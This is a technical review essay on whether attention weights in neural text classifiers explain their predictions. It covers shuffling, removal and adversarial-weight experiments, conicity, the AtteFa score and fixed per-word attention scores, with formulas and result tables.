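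The top four rows differ greatly from the rest. Vashishth and colleagues report that retraining with uniform weights caused an average relative loss of 0.1% for single texts, though their figures work out to about 0.6%. The average loss was 49.5% for pairs of texts and 51.2% for translation.

They explain the contrast with their comparison between single-text attention and a gate, which has the general form

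$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

Here $X$ is the input and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. Attention over one text fits this formula if $f$ leaves the hidden states unchanged, $g$ computes the attention scores, and softmax replaces $\sigma$. The formula does not fit tasks with two texts, because the weights on one text also depend on the other. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that the weights in single-text tasks are not really attention and do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

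The comparison helps explain why a retrained network can manage without learned weights, but a trained model's weights can still matter to its predictions. A gate that is nearly closed on "dull" keeps most of that hidden state out of the sum, which can decide the label. The test-only losses on IMDb and Yelp show that these gates affected predictions. Unlike ordinary gates, softmax weights are linked, so a higher score for one word lowers the weights of all the others.

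The results for pairs of texts are less informative than they look. In SNLI, the model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Vashishth and colleagues' model uses the hypothesis to compute the weights on the words of the premise, then passes only the weighted sum of the premise's hidden states to the last layer. With uniform weights, no information about the hypothesis reaches the last layer, and accuracy drops to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three labels. A second architecture is more accurate with learned weights, at 78.1%, but it also uses the hypothesis only to compute the weights, and its accuracy drops to the same 33.9% when they are uniform.

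Making the weights uniform therefore removed half the input along with the attention. The same is true for the questions about CNN articles, where the question reaches the last layer only through the weights on the article. Translation has a related problem, because uniform weights give the model the same average of the source sentence at every step, whichever word it has to produce next. Bibal and colleagues summarise these results as showing that attention appears to be an explanation in such tasks. The drops in performance show that these designs need attention, but a heat map could still rank the words of a premise wrongly.

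### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

Newer classifiers often put the final averaging on top of a pretrained transformer instead of an LSTM. *Error Understanding in Program Code* (2026) tests three ways of combining the token vectors in a model that labels student programs with 11 types of error. One takes their plain average, another learns attention weights with nearly the same formula as the 2019 classifiers, and the last keeps the largest value in each dimension. Each version had its own hyperparameter search and five training runs with different seeds. Keeping the largest values beat the plain average by 0.0086 F1 and learned attention by 0.0112, so attention did no better than equal weights, and if anything slightly worse. That makes sense if the transformer's layers have already gathered the relevant information into the token vectors.

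In *Pool Me Wisely*, Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) let transformer text classifiers learn the weights for this last step, and the weights ended up close to equal. Sun and Lu also saw near-uniform weights in models that divide the attention scores by a large scaling factor. A heat map of such weights would be almost evenly shaded. It wouldn't single out the wrong word, but it would make all the words look equally important, even though their polarities can differ widely.

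Equal weights do much worse when the word vectors can't adapt. Sakour and Sakour (2026), in *Enhancing Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL) Representations via Attention-Based Pooling*, classified IMDb reviews using word vectors computed from co-occurrence counts. The vectors stayed fixed during training, and the classifier had no LSTM. Accuracy was 75.64% with the plain average and 82.38% with learned attention. These are peak test accuracies without error bars, but the 6.74-point difference is far larger than any loss Vashishth and colleagues found on single texts when they retrained with uniform attention.

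The comparison with a gate helps explain the difference. An LSTM trained with uniform attention can learn this scaling in its hidden states, but Sakour and Sakour's vectors enter the average unchanged, so the attention layer is the only trained part of their model that can adjust individual words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested a model without an LSTM, but it has a trained layer that processes each word before averaging, and uniform weights lowered its F1 on IMDb by only 0.025.

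Attention clearly helps Sakour and Sakour's classifier, but its heat maps show very little about the individual review. Each word has a fixed score, as in Sun and Lu's model without an LSTM, and the weights are these scores rescaled for each text. Sakour and Sakour nevertheless describe the result as a "context-aware reading strategy". Their example is a review that calls the cinematography "brilliant" and the acting "completely awful". The classifier correctly labels it negative, but "brilliant" gets the largest weight, 0.296, compared with 0.266 for "awful" and 0.235 for "completely".

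## Replacing the weights of one text, or of every text at once

Jain and Wallace kept a trained classifier fixed, replaced the attention weights on the words of one text at a time, and checked whether the prediction changed. If it didn't, they argued, a heat map of the new weights would explain the prediction just as well as the original.

The lead example in "Attention is not Explanation" is a negative film review that the classifier gives a 0.01 probability of being positive. The heat map of its attention weights highlights "waste", but a different set of weights that emphasises "was" gives the same probability. Anyone who saw only the second heat map would attribute the prediction to "was", yet the two words can't both be mainly responsible.

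### Shuffling the weights

For each text, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, measured the total variation distance between each new prediction and the original, and took the median. For the "waste" review, the median was 0.006. They found many texts whose predictions hardly changed even though one word had a large weight.

The formulas for the classifier show when this will happen. With $p_t$ for the polarity at position $t$, the output before $\sigma$ is $\sum_t \alpha_t p_t$. Across all possible shuffles, every word gets every weight equally often, so the average output is the plain mean of the polarities, which is also the output under uniform attention. (This is why the uniform and permuted results of Vashishth and colleagues look so similar.) Single shuffles scatter around that mean with variance

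$$\frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t} \left(\alpha_t - \frac{1}{T}\right)^2 \sum_{t} \left(p_t - \bar{p}\right)^2$$

The first sum is large when the weights are uneven, and the second is large when the polarities differ. In the toy review "truly great film", with weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and polarities 0, 2 and 0, two out of three shuffles move the large weight off "great". The probability of "positive" then falls from 0.83 to 0.55, so the median change is 0.28. If an LSTM had given all three positions a polarity of 1.6, shuffling the weights would not change the probability.

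A text with one very large weight has uneven weights, so if shuffling them still doesn't change the result, either the polarities are similar or the prediction is so confident that $\sigma$ flattens the differences. In both cases, the position of the large weight matters little.

Records that the classifier labels positive for diabetes are an exception: shuffling the weights changes those predictions a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because only a handful of words in a record indicate diabetes. If a record of 1,858 words contains five such words, a shuffled weight has only a 0.3% chance of being moved to one of them.

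### Searching for the most different weights

Shuffling is a blind test, so Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial attention directly. For each text, they looked for $k$ sets of weights that solve

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

while keeping each prediction within a TVD of 0.01 of the original. Here $\hat\alpha$ is the model's own set of weights. The first term rewards distance from those weights, and the second rewards distance between the adversarial sets, so that the search doesn't find the same alternative $k$ times. In practice, they turned the limit of 0.01 into a steep penalty and used gradient descent. They then recorded the largest JSD among the sets that stayed within the limit.

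For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and alternative attention weights came close to its maximum of 0.69, meaning that the search had moved almost all the weight to other words. This was only slightly harder when a single word dominated the original heat map, and every dataset contained such texts with very different alternative weights.

Such alternatives are easy to find because the output is a weighted average of the polarities, and the search only has to match that one number. In an IMDb review of average length, it can adjust 179 weights. It can set the weights of the highlighted words to zero whenever the remaining words include some with polarities above the original output and some below it.

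Positive diabetes records often fail this condition. Suppose a few telltale words have a polarity of +6, everything else is near −1, and the original output is +4. No mixture of the other words gets above about −1, so the adversary has to keep most of its weight on the telltale words. In a negative record, thousands of words have about the same polarity, so the adversary can put the weight almost anywhere. This fits the results, where JSD was low for positive records and high for negative ones.

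The limit of 0.01 is also much looser for confident predictions. If the original probability is 0.999, the adversary can lower it to 0.989, so the sum before $\sigma$ can fall from 6.9 to 4.5. At a probability of 0.5, the sum can move by only 0.04. A high JSD on a confidently classified review is therefore partly a result of measuring change in probability.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a text may have several good explanations, in which case finding another one doesn't refute the first. They also concede that the adversarial weights might be very unlikely under the model's own attention layer.

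### Removing weights until the label changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training. In the toy review "great film dull trailer", with weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, removing the weight on "great" and rescaling gives the other words 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The output goes from +0.8 to −1, which flips the label.

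They used harder tasks than the six binary ones, namely predicting ratings of films, products and businesses on five- or ten-point scales and sorting Yahoo questions into ten topics. Some of their models apply attention to words and then to sentences, and for these they tested only the sentence weights.

Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, as one would expect from a heat map, and most of the exceptions were near-ties. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In the recurrent models with sentence attention, neither removal changed the label in 84% to 90% of texts, although these texts typically had ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

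Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the label flipped. They compared this with other orders, including by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. In 10 of the 16 models with a contextual encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

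This is expected if the polarities matter. In a two-class model, the gradient of the output before $\sigma$ with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $p_t$, the polarity that a heat map leaves out. The product of this gradient and the weight is the word's contribution to the sum. The top item by this product flipped the label on its own more often than the top item by attention in all 24 models (the 16 plus 8 without an encoder). The gradient alone did worse than attention on this measure in 14 of the 24. So the weights carry information about importance, but they are only one of the two factors in a word's contribution.

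How soon the label changed also depended heavily on the encoder. In recurrent models with attention over single words, the label often stayed the same until a large share of the weights were removed, and for some models and removal orders the median text kept its label until nearly all were removed. Labels changed much sooner when each vector could include information from only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better.

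### Why shuffling often changes so little

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, attribute the small effect of shuffling to the geometry of the hidden states. They measure how closely the vectors of a text point in the same direction with a quantity called conicity, which is the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all of them:

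$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\left(h_t, \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j\right)$$

This measure is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. The weighted sum $h_\alpha$ always lies between the hidden states, so if they form a narrow cone, any choice of weights gives a sum inside it, and the last layer receives nearly the same input.

Across Mohankumar and colleagues' 12 datasets, the conicity of ordinary LSTM states ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. To test the explanation, they trained a "Diversity LSTM", whose training loss penalizes conicity.

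| Task | Conicity of ordinary LSTM | Conicity of random directions | Conicity of Diversity LSTM | Accuracy of ordinary LSTM | Accuracy of Diversity LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 81.79 | 79.95 |
| IMDb | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 89.49 | 88.54 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 95.60 | 95.40 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 92.31 | 91.99 |
| Anemia | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 88.54 | 90.09 |

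Shuffling the attention weights changed the Diversity LSTM's predictions substantially but had little effect on the ordinary model's predictions on several datasets. Because the penalty acts directly on the similarity of the vectors, this is better evidence that similarity matters than a correlation between datasets would be. The Diversity LSTM's weights also looked more sensible. On Yelp, where punctuation makes up 11.0% of the text, the ordinary model gave it 28.6% of its attention and the Diversity LSTM gave it 3.1%.

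Mohankumar and colleagues describe the ordinary hidden states as very similar, which overstates the measured similarity. The states are far more alike than random vectors, but they are not identical. For vectors of equal length, the square of the conicity is the average cosine over all pairs. A conicity of 0.69 on IMDb therefore corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.48 between the hidden states of two words in a review, and a conicity of 0.46 on Anemia corresponds to about 0.21.

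Conicity also depends on every direction of the vectors, while the last layer of a binary classifier uses only the direction of $\theta$. Vectors that are similar overall can therefore still differ in polarity. Conicity is higher on Diabetes than on Anemia, yet predictions for the positive diabetes records depend most clearly on how the attention weights are distributed.

### Two objections to changing one text at a time

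Wiegreffe and Pinter objected, first, that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. The attention layer computes them from the hidden states, and training fits its parameters together with those of every other layer. Jain and Wallace removed this dependence by writing new weights into a trained model. No model produced these adversarial weights, so they can hardly count as an equally good account of what a model did.

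Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that "existence does not entail exclusivity". The classifier did use its own weights, even if others would have led to the same result. They find it unsurprising that the search succeeds, since there are 179 weights per review and a fresh search for every text.

The objection about detached weights is fair when the question is whether a rival model exists, but it has less force against tests of what mattered in this particular model. Replacing the weights with ones the model would never produce can still show whether the original weights mattered. If every hidden state in a review has the same polarity, a reader of the heat map would want to know that any other word would have served as well as "waste", even though the classifier did multiply "waste" by a large weight.

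Whether an explanation needs to be exclusive depends on what the attention map is for. Someone who wants one sufficient reason for a prediction can accept that others exist. Jain and Wallace hold that when several reasons are plausible, the model should highlight all of them, which a map centred on one word doesn't do.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also noted that nobody had measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. They trained the same classifier with eight random seeds and compared the weights with those of the base model. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On negative diabetes records, they differed widely between seeds, so the very different adversarial weights for those records are less impressive. Heat maps of these records are also less reliable, because a different seed could have highlighted other words.

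### One adversary for the whole dataset

To meet their own objections, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, with its own LSTM and attention layer, to imitate the base model's predictions while using different weights. For each text, the loss is

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the base model. The adversary has to compute its weights from the text with one set of parameters, so it can't choose them afresh for each review. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of different attention. With $\lambda = 0$, the second model only copies predictions.

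The values of $\lambda$ are tiny because KL can become very large. If the base model gives two words weights of 0.999 and 0.001 and the adversary gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the KL divergence is 5.9. With the $\lambda$ of 0.0008 used for IMDb, that divergence counts as much as a change of 0.005 in TVD.

Wiegreffe and Pinter used KL in the loss but reported the resulting distance as JSD. For each task, they highlighted the adversary with the best F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4. The last column below gives the adversary they pushed furthest from the base model.

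| Task | F1 of base model | F1 of adversary | JSD | TVD | TVD of a plain copy (λ = 0) | F1 of most distant adversary (its JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.643 (0.693) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.872 (0.693) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.811 (0.653) |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.885 (0.691) |

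A JSD of 0.405 is roughly equivalent to moving 78% of a text's weight to words that had none. So even under the stricter rule, the adversaries produce very different heat maps with practically no loss of F1. Except on Anemia, their predictions are also nearly as close to the base model's as those of a plain copy.

The trained adversary's attention weights are less extreme than those found text by text. Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate this with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", which every version classifies as positive with a score above 0.998. Jain and Wallace's search puts all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gives several words more than 0.1 each. When Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the difference in predictions (TVD) against the difference in attention (JSD), the text-by-text results lay well below the curve of the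 trained adversaries, so the same difference in attention came with a much smaller difference in predictions. They conclude that the original experiment considerably exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate.

However, their full results weaken the case for heat maps more than the highlighted adversaries suggest. On IMDb, another adversary reached a JSD of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905. One reached a JSD of 0.576 with an F1 of 0.938 on Anemia, and one reached a JSD of 0.624 with an F1 of 0.821 on SST. All three F1 scores are within 0.01 of the base model's. Diabetes is the only task where F1 drops clearly before the weights have moved that far, to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646. The trade-off is steepest for its positive cases, where the evidence is in a few words.

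The individual figures are noisy. On SST, raising $\lambda$ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) repeated the training with the same settings and got JSDs of 0.316 on SST and 0.482 on IMDb. They also tested AG News, where the adversary reached a JSD of 0.664 while matching the ordinary model's accuracy of 0.96. This fits the earlier finding that uniform attention barely reduces accuracy on this dataset. On question answering and sentence inference, the method did not produce clearly different weights.

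A trained adversary is a different model, which limits what it can prove about the base model. Its LSTM can store the evidence at other positions, so both heat maps could be accurate, each for its own network. Wen and colleagues found signs of this. They sorted each text's hidden states by attention weight and estimated how much information the states at each rank, pooled over the dataset, carried about the model's output. In ordinary LSTM classifiers, the most heavily weighted states were usually the most informative. This held almost as well in the adversaries, where the rank correlation was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower.

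The attention layer thus seems to give high weight to the informative vectors at whatever positions the encoder produces them. This supports using attention as a guide to hidden states, but not as a heat map over words. Because the result is pooled over the dataset, it also provides little evidence about any single text.

Tutek and Šnajder ran the same kind of experiment but had doubts about it, because an adversary that must copy the base model's predictions, including its mistakes, may have to rely on similar patterns in the data and so end up with similar attention. They also point out that a high JSD can't distinguish misleading weights from another reasonable set unless someone knows which words are relevant. Whether an adversary's weights help a simpler model is a separate test. Developers can also deliberately train a model to show misleading weights, as Pruthi and colleagues did with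 gender-biased classifiers.

### A single score for faithfulness

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, removed the need to try many values of $\lambda$. They replaced KL with JSD, which has a maximum, and scaled both parts of the loss to run from 0 to 1. One training run then gives a score they call AtteFa, for "attention faithfulness":

$$\text{AtteFa} = \min\left(\frac{\text{TVD} / 0.5}{\text{JSD} / 0.693}, \; 1\right)$$

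TVD here uses a single output, so its maximum is 0.5. A score near 0 means an adversary changed the attention completely without changing the predictions. A score near 1 means changing the attention changed the predictions to the same degree.

Besides the six usual tasks, they built artificial reviews of 50 to 100 words in which one word expresses a sentiment and every other word is "something". The scores below are averages over nine seeds.

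| Task | F1 of LSTM | F1 of its adversary | AtteFa with LSTM | AtteFa without contextual encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.733 | 0.729 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Anemia | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| SST | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| IMDb | 0.908 | 0.889 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| AG News | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.935 | 0.865 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| One sentiment word | 0.974 | 0.947 | 0.03 | 0.82 |

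The most striking result is in the last row, where the LSTM adversary reaches an F1 of 0.947 with weights that hardly overlap with the base model's, even though only one word in each review carries any information. The LSTM can copy the sentiment into the vectors of neighbouring words, where the attention layer can pick it up. A heat map of such a model could highlight "something" and leave "wonderful" blank. Without a contextual encoder, the model cannot copy sentiment between words, and the adversary's F1 falls to 0.22.

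The Diabetes row conflicts with the results of Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose most distant adversary had an F1 of 0.643. Amini and Kosseim attribute this to their weaker base model. The change in the loss from KL to JSD may also have contributed. JSD stops growing once the two sets of weights no longer overlap, so from then on the adversary can lower its loss only by matching the predictions better. KL keeps growing as the adversary moves attention to words with ever smaller original weights, so it can keep lowering its loss this way even if accuracy falls. If the loss did contribute, the curves of Wiegreffe and Pinter overstate how much accuracy is lost when the attention is moved.

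High scores are harder to trust than low ones, because a low score means training found alternative weights that work, while a high score may only mean that training failed to find them. In artificial reviews where a quarter of the words express a sentiment, the model without a contextual encoder scored between 0.47 and 0.50 with five seeds and below 0.005 with the other four. No run scored near the average of 0.27, and the four low scores prove that alternative weights exist. Amini and Kosseim note that the score also depends on how well the base model learned its task.

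### Keeping each vector close to its word

If the encoder causes the problem, training it differently should help. Tutek and Šnajder suspected that ordinary training gives an LSTM no reason to remember which word it read at each position, because the model only has to predict the label of the whole text. Besides the penalty that ties each hidden state to its word's embedding, they tried appending the embedding to the hidden state. They also tried adding a second task, in which the model guesses randomly hidden words from the words around them.

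The table gives F1 with the trained weights and the change after shuffling them, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Embedding appended | Tied to embedding | Guessing hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 / −5.0 | 83.7 / −4.7 | 83.5 / −18.0 | 82.8 / −15.6 |
| IMDb | 88.3 / −13.4 | 88.3 / −14.0 | 87.1 / −43.3 | 87.5 / −26.5 |
| AG News | 95.9 / −3.9 | 95.9 / −2.6 | 95.0 / −14.6 | 95.2 / −6.6 |
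| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 / −14.1 | 91.3 / −28.2 | 91.4 / −43.2 | 91.5 / −66.0 |
| Anemia | 92.4 / −22.4 | 92.8 / −22.2 | 91.3 / −27.6 | 89.7 / −37.7 |

Both the tying penalty and the word-guessing task make the predictions depend much more on the attention weights, usually lowering F1 by about a point. Appending the embedding helps only on 20 Newsgroups, probably because the LSTM's part of the vector can still give every position enough information to predict the label.

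Tutek and Šnajder then trained adversaries against the model that had been trained with the word-guessing task. Apart from one outlying point on Diabetes, these adversaries agreed less with the model's predictions at the same distance in attention than those trained against the model without the task. Adversaries were harder to find but still possible, and Tutek and Šnajder don't consider their remedy foolproof.

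Shuffling attention weights may strongly affect a model's predictions even if the model gives each word much the same weight in every text. On the four sentiment datasets of Mohankumar and colleagues, the Diversity LSTM gave adjectives 49% more attention than the ordinary model did. A classifier that gave each adjective a fixed high score in every review could produce the same increase, and shuffling would disrupt its predictions too.

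## Weights averaged over the dataset: one number per word

In Sun and Lu's model without an LSTM, every word has a fixed attention score:

$$a_w = \frac{v \cdot e_w}{c}$$

where $e_w$ is the embedding of word $w$, $v$ is a vector learned in training, and $c$ is a constant called the scaling factor. The word's polarity, $p_w = \theta \cdot e_w$, is fixed too.

The trained classifier therefore comes down to a list with two numbers for each word. Its output $s$ is the sum of the polarities, each multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha_t$ at its position, and the text is positive if $s$ is above zero. The other words in the text affect a word's weight only through the softmax, and their order makes no difference. (The simpler model in Wiegreffe and Pinter's guide-weights test also gives each word a fixed score when it learns its own attention.)

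### Why training gives high scores to words linked to a label

The model learns that "great" and "dull" matter more than "film" because of how the output responds to a word's attention score:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_t} = \alpha_t \, (p_{w_t} - s)$$

Raising a word's score moves the output towards that word's polarity. For a positive review, training acts to increase $s$, so it raises the scores of words whose polarity is above the current output and lowers the others. For a negative review, it does the reverse.

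In the toy review "truly great film", the words have polarities 0, 2 and 0, and equal starting weights give an $s$ of 0.67. The derivative is +0.44 for "great" and −0.22 for each of the other two words. In "truly dull film", training pushes the output down, so the push is +0.44 for "dull" and again −0.22 for each of the other two words. The scores of "great" and "dull" both rise, while the scores of "truly" and "film", which appear in both kinds of review, fall each time.

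Sun and Lu derive this for the full model, in which the embeddings, $v$ and $\theta$ all change together. They treat the push on neutral words as roughly zero, but it should be negative under the formula as long as the model classifies most texts correctly, which would only widen the gap.

A side effect of training can disrupt the ordering. To increase the polarity of "great", training moves its embedding in the direction of $\theta$, and it moves the embedding of "dull" the opposite way. If $v$ points partly in the same direction as $\theta$, these movements also raise the attention score of "great" and lower that of "dull". The changes are reversed if $v$ points partly the other way. As the scaling factor increases, this effect grows relative to the one that raises both scores.

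Both patterns appeared in the experiments. With a scaling factor of 10, words linked to either label generally scored higher than neutral words on SST, IMDb and 20 Newsgroups. With a factor of 100 on SST, positive words scored lower than neutral ones. A penalty that kept $v \cdot \theta$ small restored the ordering but didn't noticeably improve accuracy.

These comparisons leave out many words, including those with a moderate link to a label. To count as positive, a word had to occur more than three times as often in positive texts as in negative ones. To count as neutral, it had to occur about equally often in both.

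### A proof for a simple case

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, prove a result of this kind for almost the same model. They measure a word's link to the labels by its signed frequency,

$$f_w = \frac{N_w^+ - N_w^-}{nT}$$

where $N_w^+$ and $N_w^-$ are the numbers of times the word occurs in positive and negative texts, and $nT$ is the total number of words in $n$ texts of length $T$. After a single training step of size $\eta$, the embedding of each word is its random starting vector plus $\frac{\eta}{2} f_w \theta$, up to a small error. So a word's polarity after one step already reflects how much more often it occurs with one label than with the other.

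They then keep the embeddings fixed and train only the attention vector. Here they assume that each text contains exactly one word that occurs only with that text's label, and that every other word is equally common with both labels. The attention vector grows without limit, so the softmax puts more and more of the weight on the top-scoring words. If the vector settles on a direction, the label-specific word in each text is among that text's top-scoring words. Some irrelevant words could share the top score, but not all of them, and under a further condition none do.

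Besides its assumption about the texts, the theorem requires embeddings with far more dimensions than any real classifier has. By its formula, even a dataset of two texts with two words each would need more than $10^{44}$ dimensions.

The experiments are more relevant in practice. Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters on IMDb and Yelp reviews and found that a word's attention score increased with the strength of its link to either label, and its polarity followed the direction of that link. However, they first removed words that occurred fewer than 50 times and stop words, which often include "not". This makes it harder for a model to use anything except single words.

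Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern after adding a self-attention layer that mixes information between words. The training loss was about 0.00001, compared with about 0.1 for the simple model, so the extra layer clearly made a difference. But they plotted scores for the original embeddings, not for the mixed vectors that the larger model's final attention uses. The plots therefore show that single words matter in this model, but not how much its attention weights for one review depend on context. Wu and colleagues say their account covers only word frequencies, not how a model learns relations between words.

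A model may learn those relations later. In *Context Staircase* (2026), Yao, Hang and Xu trained networks whose parameters start out very small, and found that a word's embedding first reflects how the word alone relates to the label, then how its combinations with context words do. In their addition task, the embeddings of the numbers first lined up in order of size, and those of odd and even numbers separated only later. They explain that an update involving more context words multiplies more of the tiny starting embeddings together, so it is much weaker at first. If the same holds for text classifiers, a fixed list of word scores would describe a model best early in training.

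Relying on a fixed list of words can cause errors when context reverses a word's meaning. *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* (2023) describes a text in which two sentiment words are ironic. The classifier gave them the most attention, gave little to the decisive word "leave", and mislabeled the text.

Fixed scores can still be useful. In the theory of Barnfield and colleagues, a token's score is also the product of its vector with one learned vector, regardless of its neighbours. Attention of this kind can detect much weaker signals than equal weights can, and two training steps are enough for the learned vector to start pointing towards the signal. The entire advantage over equal weights comes from fixed scores and a softmax, which Sakour and Sakour's classifier also uses.

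### From one dominant word to equal weights

The scaling factor controls how uneven the weights are. With a small factor, minor differences between embeddings become large differences between scores, and nearly all the weight goes to one word. With a very large factor, all the scores are close to zero and the weights are almost equal. Sun and Lu trained a separate model for each value of the factor. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

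| Scaling factor | SST | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST with LSTM | IMDb with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 79.8 | 87.7 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 81.7 | 87.8 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 81.4 | 88.4 |

On SST without an LSTM, accuracy fell from 82.2% at a factor of 10 to 79.6% at 10,000, where the weights were almost equal. The difference is about 47 of the 1,821 test sentences, and each setting was run only once. Accuracy did not fall this way on IMDb or 20 Newsgroups. Equal weights reduce accuracy so little because the model can put the same information into the polarities. On SST, the polarities of label-linked words were larger at a factor of 100 than at 10, so those words still dominated the average without large attention weights.

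At the other extreme, the models without an LSTM do little better than guessing. The derivative above suggests why. Once one word has almost all the weight, the output equals that word's polarity and every derivative is close to zero, so training can hardly correct a bad choice of word.

With an LSTM, the same setting gives 79.8% on SST and 87.7% on IMDb, close to the best results. This fits Tutek and Šnajder's finding that a single hidden state often contains enough information to classify the whole sentence. A heat map of such a model would put nearly all the shading on one word, and the classifier would still be right most of the time, even if that word had nothing to do with the sentiment.

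### What softmax does to an average

Sun and Lu also averaged each word's weights over the SST test sentences. Words linked to a label mostly had higher averages than neutral words, but a few neutral words had very high averages. Sun and Lu traced this to the three-word text "is this progress". All three words had negative attention scores, but "progress" had a somewhat higher score than the other two, so it got the largest weight.

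For example, if the scores were −2, −2 and −0.5, with "progress" scoring −0.5, the weights would be 0.15, 0.15 and 0.69. Adding one word with a score of 2 would lower the weight of "progress" to 0.07 without changing its score. The heat map of the short text correctly shows the weights the model used, but a reader could easily take it to mean that "progress" is an important word for the model, even though the list of scores shows otherwise.

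Averaging weights can therefore misrepresent even a model that is nothing but a list. Suppose "good" has a score of 2 and "awful" a score of 4, and each has so far appeared only alongside three words with a score of 0. Their weights in those texts are 0.71 and 0.95. Now a review contains both words, plus three words with a score of 0:

| | Weight of "good" | Weight of "awful" | Output if the polarities are +3 and −2 |
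|---|---|---|---|
| Weights the model computes | 0.11 | 0.84 | −1.34 |
| Averaged weights, rescaled | 0.39 | 0.52 | +0.13 |

Using the averaged weights flips the label, even though the model ignores context. A weight can't exceed 1, so "good" and "awful" received almost equal weights when each was the only strong word in its text. The difference between their scores only shows in the weights when both words appear in the same text. An experimenter who saw the label flip might wrongly conclude that the weights were specific to the review.

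This hardly matters in long texts where no word dominates, because each weight is nearly proportional to $e^{a_w}$ and rescaling the averages almost restores the original weights. Short texts, such as those in SST, are the most likely to be affected.

It would be safer to fit one score per word so that the softmax of these scores comes as close as possible to the weights the model computes across the training texts. For a model without a contextual encoder, the match is exact, because the ratio of the weights of words $i$ and $j$, $e^{a_i - a_j}$, is the same in every text that contains both. With an LSTM, the difference between the best fit and the model's weights is the part of the attention that depends on the particular text.

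Some models avoid the problem by leaving out the softmax. In *Text Classification with Lexicon from PreAttention Mechanism* (2020), a word's weight is $\sigma(v \cdot e_w + b)$, with no division by the other words' scores. A word with a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.88 in every text, so its average weight equals its weight in any one text.

### A table of words for each label

Researchers have also used averages as explanations in their own right. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, considered single heat maps too fragile, since a model may attend to punctuation or stop words in a particular text. They built a table that gives the importance of each word $w$ for each label $l$:

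$$I(w, l) = \frac{\sum_{\xi \in C_l} \sum_{t} \alpha_t^{\xi} \, [w_t = w]}{N_w + \gamma}$$

$C_l$ is the set of training texts that the model assigns to label $l$, correctly or not. The numerator is the total attention that $w$ receives in those texts. $N_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the whole training set, and dividing by it keeps words from ranking high just because they're common. The constant $\gamma$, set to 1,000, keeps the scores of rare words low.

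If "awful" occurs 400 times and gets a total weight of 200 in reviews the model labels negative, its importance for that label is 200/1,400, or 0.14. A word that occurs ten times, with a weight of 0.9 each time, has an importance of 9/1,010, or 0.009.

Shi and colleagues write these numbers as probabilities of a word given a label, but they don't add up to 1 over the vocabulary. Without $\gamma$, a word's entries for all labels add up to exactly its average attention weight. The table therefore splits each word's average weight by the label the model predicted for the texts containing the word.

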